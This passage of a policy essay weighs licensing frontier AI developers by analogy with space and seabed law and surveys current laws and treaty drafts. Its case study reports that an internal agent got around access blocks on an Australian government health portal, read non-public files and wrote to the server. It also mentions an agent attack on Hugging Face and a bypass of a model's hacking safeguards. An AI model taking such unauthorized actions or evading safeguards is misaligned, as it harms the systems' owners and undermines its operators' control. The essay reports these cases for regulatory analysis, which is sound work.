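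A licence triggered by dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting problem but give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. The ISA's reliance on self-reporting has a similar weakness.

Public release is the easiest event for a regulator to see, because it has a date, the finished model can be tested, and the company has to make the release known to attract customers. But developers also use their models internally, sometimes without the safeguards they add for the public. A release licence would not cover that use, and there are too many instances for a regulator to approve each one. OpenAI's 2026 review of its own records covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A regulator could only license internal use as a whole, for example on condition that the company cuts its test systems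 off from the internet and keeps records for inspectors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company itself. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. American law approves medicines individually, but it already regulates many banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change quickly and one failure can spread through the firm. Rules for the company could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require, so they are not arguing specifically for a licence.

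A licence for the whole company would resemble an ISA exploration contract more than a launch licence, because it would cover years of work instead of a single event. But spending is another imperfect proxy, and a company that copied its rivals' methods could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion. A developer could also divide its spending among affiliates unless the rule counted the whole group. The ISA has faced this problem with The Metals Company's subsidiaries.

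It still seems best to license the company, because its spending appears in accounts and changes more slowly than training methods. The licence could require the company to give notice of large training runs and get approval for public releases. Officials would then use a compute threshold only to decide when to look more closely, so setting it wrongly would do less damage.

### Which state is appropriate

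Suppose a developer is incorporated in one country, trains its models in a second, employs its engineers in a third and rents computers from a cloud provider based in a fourth. Its users live around the world. Each of these countries has some power over the developer.

| Link to the developer | What that state could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Set rules for all the company's work and punish it for violations | Cannot inspect a data centre abroad without the host's consent |
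| Data centre | Inspect the site or shut it down | The company can move its work elsewhere |
| Staff | Question employees and search offices | Staff can relocate or work remotely |
| Cloud provider | Make the provider report on a customer or drop it | Some developers own their hardware |
| Users | Refuse the company access to the market | Does not reach models the company keeps for itself |

The state where a data centre is located has more physical power over it than any government has over a satellite in orbit, because the state can send inspectors inside. But that power may not last, since a developer can copy its model weights to another country over a network. The state of incorporation is better placed to supervise the company over time, because it keeps its authority when the company moves to another data centre.

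Two states could split the licensing. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need licences to train and to deploy them. He was writing about American law, but the same split would work across a border, with the host state licensing the site and the home state licensing the developer. As with the ISA and sponsoring states, each might rely on the other to supervise the company.

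The UNCLOS rule on effective control would also be useful here, because if a developer trained its models through a subsidiary in a lenient country, the parent's home state would have to give permission too. For American developers, most of these links currently lead back to the United States, so deciding which state is responsible is less urgent than it is for many satellites. That would change if a strict American licence drove training abroad.

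### After a developer publishes its weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a regulator could not stop people using them by withdrawing the developer's licence.

Space law has some experience with operators no longer controlling an object they launched, because companies sell satellites in orbit. But a sold satellite is still one object with one operator, while a published model may have thousands of copies in dozens of countries. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional panel in October 2026 said liability may be harder to establish after several parties have modified an open-source model. AI companies make the same point, according to McCabe in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*,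 though they have an obvious interest in making it.

Under a rule like Article VI, whoever runs a copy would most naturally count as carrying out the activity, so that person's state should supervise it. Many of those states would not know that the copy existed. A rule like the one for launching States would instead make the developer's home state permanently liable for every copy. Victims would always have a government to claim from, but that government would be paying for harm caused by strangers' changes, so it would probably ban publication altogether.

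A due-diligence rule is more reasonable. The home state would be responsible for its own decision to allow publication, including whether it made the developer test what other people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Publication should therefore need separate approval even if the company holds a general licence, because a refusal would have no effect once the model is published.

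### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal. This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI attributes the incident to an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

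The agent's task was to research medical spending. It went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, which blocked its access to some of the information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small file to the server. Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, while the Australian timeline puts it early on 19 June, probably because of the time difference.

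The direct harm was small. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems with individual claims. Neither the government nor the company found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and the agent's contact with three other Australian sites "entirely normal". The second description looks generous, because Information Age later reported that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

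The delay angered the government more. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review that followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologized to members of Parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

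### Would the United States answer for it?

Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor UNCLOS makes states responsible for AI developers, so only the general law applies to the Medicare case today. The table shows what would happen if governments extended the other rules to AI.

| Rule | Would the United States be responsible? | What Australia would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article VI, on Cheng's strict reading | Yes, however careful its officials were | The intrusion would have broken an international obligation if the US government had done it |
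| The seabed rule | Only if it had failed in due diligence | American law or supervision was inadequate; for compensation, that this caused damage |
| General law | Only for breach of a narrower duty of its own | American officials knew, or must have known, of the intrusion and did not act |

All three rules depend on something a company did, and it is not clear that an AI agent's act counts as an act of its developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, notes in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that American law treats an AI agent's intrusion very differently. Article VI would partly avoid this problem because it covers a company's "activities", and running the agent was OpenAI's activity whether or not anyone there intended the result.

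The harder question is which obligation the intrusion broke. If an American intelligence officer had read the same files, it would have been espionage, which international law does not clearly prohibit. The rule against intervention requires coercion, and looking up health statistics is not coercive. The agent's conduct also fell far short of a use of force. Australia's best argument would be that the agent violated Australian sovereignty by entering and writing to a government server on Australian territory. But governments disagree about whether a minor intrusion violates sovereignty, and the United Kingdom has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule of this kind. The Australian Army Research Centre, writing about autonomous cyber tools used by states, also accepts that how international law applies can be uncertain.

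Australia could therefore lose even under the strictest rule of attribution. Article VI works in space partly because other parts of the treaty prohibit things a company could do, such as causing harmful contamination. The seabed rule likewise depends on the standards in UNCLOS and the ISA's regulations. An AI treaty that copied either rule would also have to state what developers and their systems must not do.

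If a treaty forbade unauthorized access to foreign government computers, the United States would have a weak defence under the seabed rule. It had no federal licence for frontier developers in June 2026, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber expects states to have laws, enforcement and monitoring. The United States could argue that the danger was hard to foresee because the intrusion came a month before the Hugging Face attack, but each new incident weakens that argument. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said of lawsuits against developers that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same would apply to governments, whose duty of care rises as they learn more about a risk. The 29-day delay would be a separate failing if American law had not required prompt notice.

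The World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019) explains that, under the general law, a state is responsible for private hackers only if it directs them or adopts their conduct. OpenAI's agent was doing the company's own research. But the United States could be responsible if a company broke into a foreign network on the government's instructions, under the American programme for private-sector cyber operations that Just Security describes.

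That leaves the duty from the Corfu Channel case, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Some governments accept that this duty covers computer networks, while others are wary of it. Australia would struggle to show that American officials knew about the intrusion in June, because OpenAI apparently found out only in August. If the agent was running on servers outside the United States, the duty might not fall on the United States.

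### A victim with its own courts

The Medicare intrusion affected a server in Australia, whereas a collision between two satellites happens outside either state's territory. Australia has its own police, courts and legislature, so it did not have to rely on a claim against the United States. It is still unclear whether Australian criminal law covers what happened. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether one was committed.

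In November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would place a duty much like due diligence directly on the developer rather than on its home state. Australia could enforce the offence fairly well against a company that wants Australian customers, but much less well against others, because an AI agent can reach Australian websites even if its developer doesn't sell there.

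Australia would also still depend on the developer to find out what happened. Other governments can track a satellite whether or not its owner reports a problem. But Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not detect the agent, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI searched its own records. An Australian regulator has no power to search those records in California, but an American regulator could if Congress gave it the right to inspect them.

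## What AI laws already authorize and supervise

AI laws provide much less control than a space licence or an ISA contract. Congress, for example, has not given any American regulator the right to search a frontier developer's records. Space and seabed law combine five functions: permission before an activity starts, enforceable conditions, monitoring while it continues, a power to stop it, and a state that answers to other states for it. None of the AI laws and accords below makes a state answerable to others, which only international law can do. They put duties on companies instead.

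| Law or arrangement | Prior permission | Enforceable conditions | Monitoring during operation | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | No; the developer notifies the Commission | Yes, backed by fines | Incident reports; the Commission can demand documents and test the model | Yes; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | In effect yes, for services open to the public | Yes, mainly on content | Inspections | Yes; suspension of the service |
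| California's SB 53 | No | The developer must follow its own published framework | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No; large developers register | Much as in California | Incident reports | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | Much as in California | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, for 18 days | Yes, if the order was lawful | None specified | In effect yes |
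| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | No |

Only China's filing system works as a standing licence. The EU requires notification and has strong powers over models after release. The American state laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits. The accord is a promise to accept audits.

### Europe and China

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk" (Article 51) and requires its developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks (Article 52). Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

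The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, including through its source code, and appoint outside experts to do so. Article 93 lets it call on a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

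On paper, the Commission can therefore do more about a released model than the FAA can about a satellite in orbit. But it has no authority over a model before release. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a test like the one that led to the Medicare intrusion could fall outside the Act.

China controls the release of some generative AI services. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Although the text calls this step a filing, officials can delay or reject it, so a developer has to wait for their acceptance before launching. Officials can also inspect the service, require an explanation of its training data, and suspend it for serious violations.

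The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot might write, including politically forbidden content. The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They require prior permission, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does, but only for publishing, so they would not stop a dangerous training run or an internal agent that escapes its limits.

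### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's law holds developers to their own plans, as the FCC did with DISH. But the FCC had agreed to DISH's plan, while nobody in California approves a developer's framework, and a developer can weaken its framework by publishing the new version with its reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. ARI also objects that no law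 requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This criticism fits the state laws better than the EU Act, which at least requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

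New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which was the closest any of the three states came to controlling release.

The annual audits in Illinois' SB 315 add an outside check, but how much they reveal will depend on what the auditor measures the company against. An audit against a developer's own framework does not test whether the developer's public reports are complete or its redactions justified, as Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law.

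California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would not have needed a licence or a certificate to release a model, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.

### A federal licence by letter

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

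Ten days later the government required a licence anyway. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to every destination and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The order did not strictly contradict Section 3(c), which limits only the powers created by that section, but it greatly weakened the reassurance.

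Anthropic said officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem because the Commerce Department's regulations deal with transfers. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a frontier model can stay on American servers while customers abroad use it through the cloud. Experts therefore doubted that the department had the authority it claimed.

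The procedure was also weak. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which took place on 9 June, three days before the order. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but not why one was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A licensing statute would normally specify what a company had to prove and when the government could withdraw its permission.

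The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. These promises look like licence conditions, but with the controls lifted, there was no licence to attach them to. The department's main way of enforcing them would be to threaten new controls.

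### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the results.

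At a later meeting with administration officials, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could each pass a different audit.

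The accord is not legally enforceable, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting without signing. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments may still shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies outside the accord. If a court were willing to hear the claim, a victim suing a developer that had never hired an auditor could point to competitors that had as evidence of reasonable conduct.

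### What supervisors can see

Among the main Western supervisors, only the EU AI Office has a general legal right to examine a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release, but these tests need the developer's agreement, and no statute lets the institute require them. It may see a great deal when a company cooperates, but a company that expected a bad result could decline the test or delay it until after release.

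The British institute's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), also depends on cooperation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

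Staff at CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, have also had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening because there are no public reports.

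The voluntary testing framework has the same problem. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to release it. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the hacking tests would help companies train models to pass them. But the government could publish who gets access, for how long, and what happens after a bad result. The Seabed Disputes Chamber raised a similar objection to private sponsorship agreements.

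An evaluator embedded in the company could see what a pre-release test misses, such as internal models, failed experiments and the logs of agents at work. That access would have helped in the Medicare case. But if the evaluator works there by invitation, the company can limit the evaluator's access or end the arrangement. By contrast, an ISA inspector has at least a contractual right to board the contractor's ship.

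### Who decides to stop

In June 2026 two developers held back models under government pressure. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, probably because it could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

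Both interventions concerned who could use a finished model. Neither stopped training, and the government has left companies to decide whether to do so. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that, under these practices, developers should start or resume a run only when their own leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment.

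The practices define the problem better than California's law. They cover any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if no one is hurt, as well as near misses. The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly qualify, but developers are not legally required to follow the practices.

Congress could give the federal government the power to halt AI development or use. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown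 after certain catastrophic incidents. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would fill the largest gap in American law because it would apply to internal use. It would not be a licence, since a developer could proceed until the Secretary intervened, and the Secretary would need to know about the danger in time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is reworking it, so far without the other's agreement. Her party takes control of Congress in January, but a Republican president can veto what it passes.

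### The case against licensing

The June episode is good evidence for the objection that officials could use a licence to favour or punish particular companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the export order was retaliation, but if it was, Anthropic had few grounds for challenging it because there were no published criteria.

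The objection applies mainly to discretionary licensing. ARI, which wants mandatory standards, also wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. A statute could list the grounds for refusal, require written reasons and allow court appeals.

Industry could also capture the regulator. Smith notes that machine-learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities, so the agency would have to learn from the people it supervises. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISSI develop its testing methods with developers. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Her remedy is ordinary administrative law, with public notice, comments and a stated reason for each change. This would slow the agency down, making the next complaint harder to address.

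Developers worry that a slow agency would hold up useful products. Anthropic argued in June that a standard allowing a model to be recalled over one narrow flaw "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. OpenAI proposes a compulsory evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer may go ahead. The evaluator could not block the release even if the model did badly. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed.

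Without enough staff, a review deadline turns into automatic approval, as it could under the European Parliament committee's version of the EU Space Act. Khan says OpenAI's requirement would bind only as far as CAISSI's capacity allows, and $10 million a year does not buy much capacity. But she counts only about five frontier laboratories, and thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than waiting for a private auditing industry to develop.

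There is little evidence on cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), but a single federal licence would reduce that inconsistency. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It is little help in estimating what a licence for a handful of developers would cost.

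Even a cheap licence could protect companies that already have one from new competitors. Smith warned in 2024 that complex requirements might lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms, and Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. A high threshold spares most small companies, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations. For companies above the threshold, the fee would be small compared with the cost of training, but a delay of several months could be serious for a company with one product. The government could reduce established companies' advantage by paying for evaluations itself and giving new applicants the same deadlines as established ones.

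The hardest objection to licensing to answer is that nobody knows what standard a model should have to meet. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or a model's ability to improve its successors, and a regulator that refused licences based on poor tests would make arbitrary decisions. This is a good reason not to begin with a licence that certifies a model as safe, but a weaker reason to have no licence at all, because an agency can already check whether a developer secures its weights, isolates its test agents, keeps usable logs and reports incidents promptly. Space regulators similarly require tracking data and disposal plans, although they cannot guarantee that a satellite will never collide with anything.

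## Treaty proposals for AI and the case for and against this model

Several proposed treaties would give states international duties over AI developers, which no existing AI law does. These proposals rely less than space law on claims for damage and more on trade restrictions, inspections and, in two drafts, the threat of force.

### Proposals that work through states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the IAIO would check whether the state's system met international standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those states. One model for this arrangement is the Financial Action Task Force,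 which sets standards against money laundering.

A state could therefore lose trade for supervising its companies badly, even if no company had caused any damage. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organization and that their trade rules would then give other states a reason to join. The plan does not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

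Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that Trager's group would also require companies to get licences for large training runs, with cloud providers refusing service to companies without them. The paper itself proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" for models above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would test these models during development and examine their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

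Scholefield and colleagues give states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing their treaty. This seems to mean a duty to enforce, as "responsibility" does in Article 139 of UNCLOS, and not that every breach by a company is also a breach by the state.

Other drafts would ban frontier development instead of licensing it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would destroy humanity. The draft would require each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. States would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations in advance to a new international agency, which could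 refuse a run or order a pause.

It is unclear whether a state would breach this duty if a company secretly trained a banned model despite careful inspections. The Seabed Disputes Chamber read "ensure" as requiring only adequate efforts, so treaty drafters who want "prevent" to require more would need to state that explicitly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, published a similar agreement in November 2025 that starts with only the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), runs in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. About 30 models had passed 10^25 calculations by 2025, so the agreement would stop frontier training as companies now practise it.

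| Proposal | What a state must do about developers | Who checks the state | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Regulate them to international standards | The IAIO | Import bans, possibly chip export bans |
| Conditional safety treaty | Have large models audited; pause dangerous ones | A network of safety institutes, possibly international inspectors | Incentives such as trade and shared benefits |
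| Draft treaty published with the book | Ban the largest training runs; report smaller ones | A new agency with its own inspectors | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| MIRI's agreement | Much the same | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | Sanctions; force as a last resort |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for MIRI's agreement does not yet exist. MIRI argues that it can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss. It suggests that the two governments start with smaller steps, such as tracking AI chips at home and notifying each other before major training runs.

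### The Council of Europe's convention

Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires much less of states than these proposals would. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it intends to do so.

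The European Commission (2025) explains that a party can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other appropriate measures. It proposed that the EU apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act and other EU law. The convention does not cover national security activities.

Like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the convention governs companies through states and lets each state choose its method. But Article VI requires authorization and continuing supervision, while a party to the convention could argue that voluntary guidance was an appropriate measure. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of companies partly to the convention's origins in the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. The convention aims to make AI activities comply with parties' existing obligations on human rights,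 democracy and the rule of law, an aim that covers a biased hiring system more easily than an insecure training run.

### Harding's argument from the Outer Space Treaty

In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020), who worked at the AI company DeepMind, uses the 1967 treaty to argue that rivals can agree on rules for a new technology. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted it during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She thinks its short text was an advantage, because governments did not wait until they could predict every problem.

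Harding also writes that the treaty does not account for the abilities of private companies such as SpaceX. This is fair if she means detailed commercial rules, but Article VI expressly covers non-governmental entities. Article VI also helps her argument, since the two powers settled who would answer for private companies while there were still very few. She explains in Next Big Idea Club's *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* that her interest is mainly in the politics of the treaty, so her case supports an early agreement more than any particular form of licensing.

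Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that a treaty's first rules would probably be wrong or go out of date, so governments also need a body that can adjust them. He added that AI, unlike rockets in the 1960s, is already everywhere. The space treaty needed later rules on debris, but national regulators tightened those rules without such a body. Seabed law has one, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has still not finished its mining rules.

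### The case for the model

The United States and China already have the power to license frontier developers, because a developer needs a legal home, data centres and chips, and some government can control each of these. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, although the order's legal basis was doubtful. Most other states have much less power over developers, and it comes mainly from controlling access to their markets.

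The model also assumes that responsibility gives a state a reason to use this power. Nauru's request for legal advice, the laws that sponsors passed after 2011 and the launching States' reimbursement rules all support this, because governments were protecting themselves from a large bill. The United States, by contrast, still has no licence for some newer missions in orbit, where a claim against it has seemed unlikely. A treaty without consequences for poor supervision would probably change little. Trade restrictions could be one such consequence, and a government would feel them sooner than a claim for compensation.

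Supporters can also argue that national licences make common standards binding, as they did with limits on how long dead satellites may stay in orbit. AI laws have begun to converge in a similar way, since the EU and several American states all use compute thresholds.

Safety standards for AI will be harder to make binding. Engineers can estimate how long a satellite will stay in orbit, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Information security is a better place to start, because inspectors already check it in other high-risk industries. Competition can also weaken a standard, as it did Canada's target for satellite disposal.

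### When a state wants its companies to win

A government that supervises a developer may also want it to beat foreign rivals. Nauru's agreement with NORI is strong evidence that a supervisor's financial interest can weaken its powers. That case is less relevant to the United States or China, which do not depend on one company's payments. The American order to speed up seabed mining permits is a closer comparison for them, because it favoured a national industry over a regime that most other states accept.

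The conflict of interest is greater when the government is also a customer. A treaty limited to civilian AI would leave out the military systems in which a government most wants to keep its lead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries studied, and that outsiders cannot tell whether rules are unpublished or do not exist.

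MIRI replies that no state gains from building superhuman machines that escape human control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. This is a good reply if governments come to see AI as similarly dangerous, but a government that thinks the risk is small will still put winning first.

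Even a government that restrains its developers may do so in its own interest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that unilateral controls on frontier models can cause damage. It recommends clear legislation, institutions able to enforce it, and arrangements that let allied cyber defenders keep using a model when a government restricts it. A treaty could make such arrangements a condition of using the controls.

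### Harm that nobody can undo

Holding a state responsible after the event does little good if no payment can repair the harm, and none if nobody is left to claim. The Cosmos 954 settlement is only weak evidence on this point, because Canada's loss was mostly the cost of cleaning up.

EchoStar-7 is a closer comparison, because no penalty could move the satellite to its promised orbit once its fuel was low. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on penalties after the fact, although a badly placed satellite is a far smaller problem than a dangerous model whose weights have spread around the world.

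The space and seabed rules also apply before any damage occurs, since a state can breach its duty to supervise even if nothing goes wrong. Under a similar AI rule, a government could breach its duty by letting a company start a large training run without adequate security.

Another state would still have to notice the breach in time to act. The draft treaty published with the book therefore requires notice before a training run starts and lets the international agency examine the model at intermediate stages. Scholefield and colleagues also want compulsory incident reports, partly because people may support strict rules only after they see concrete harm. These reports could help governments learn from repeated small failures, but would come too late if the first serious failure were catastrophic. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason not to build the system around liability,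 and it makes prior permission more important.

### States that stay outside

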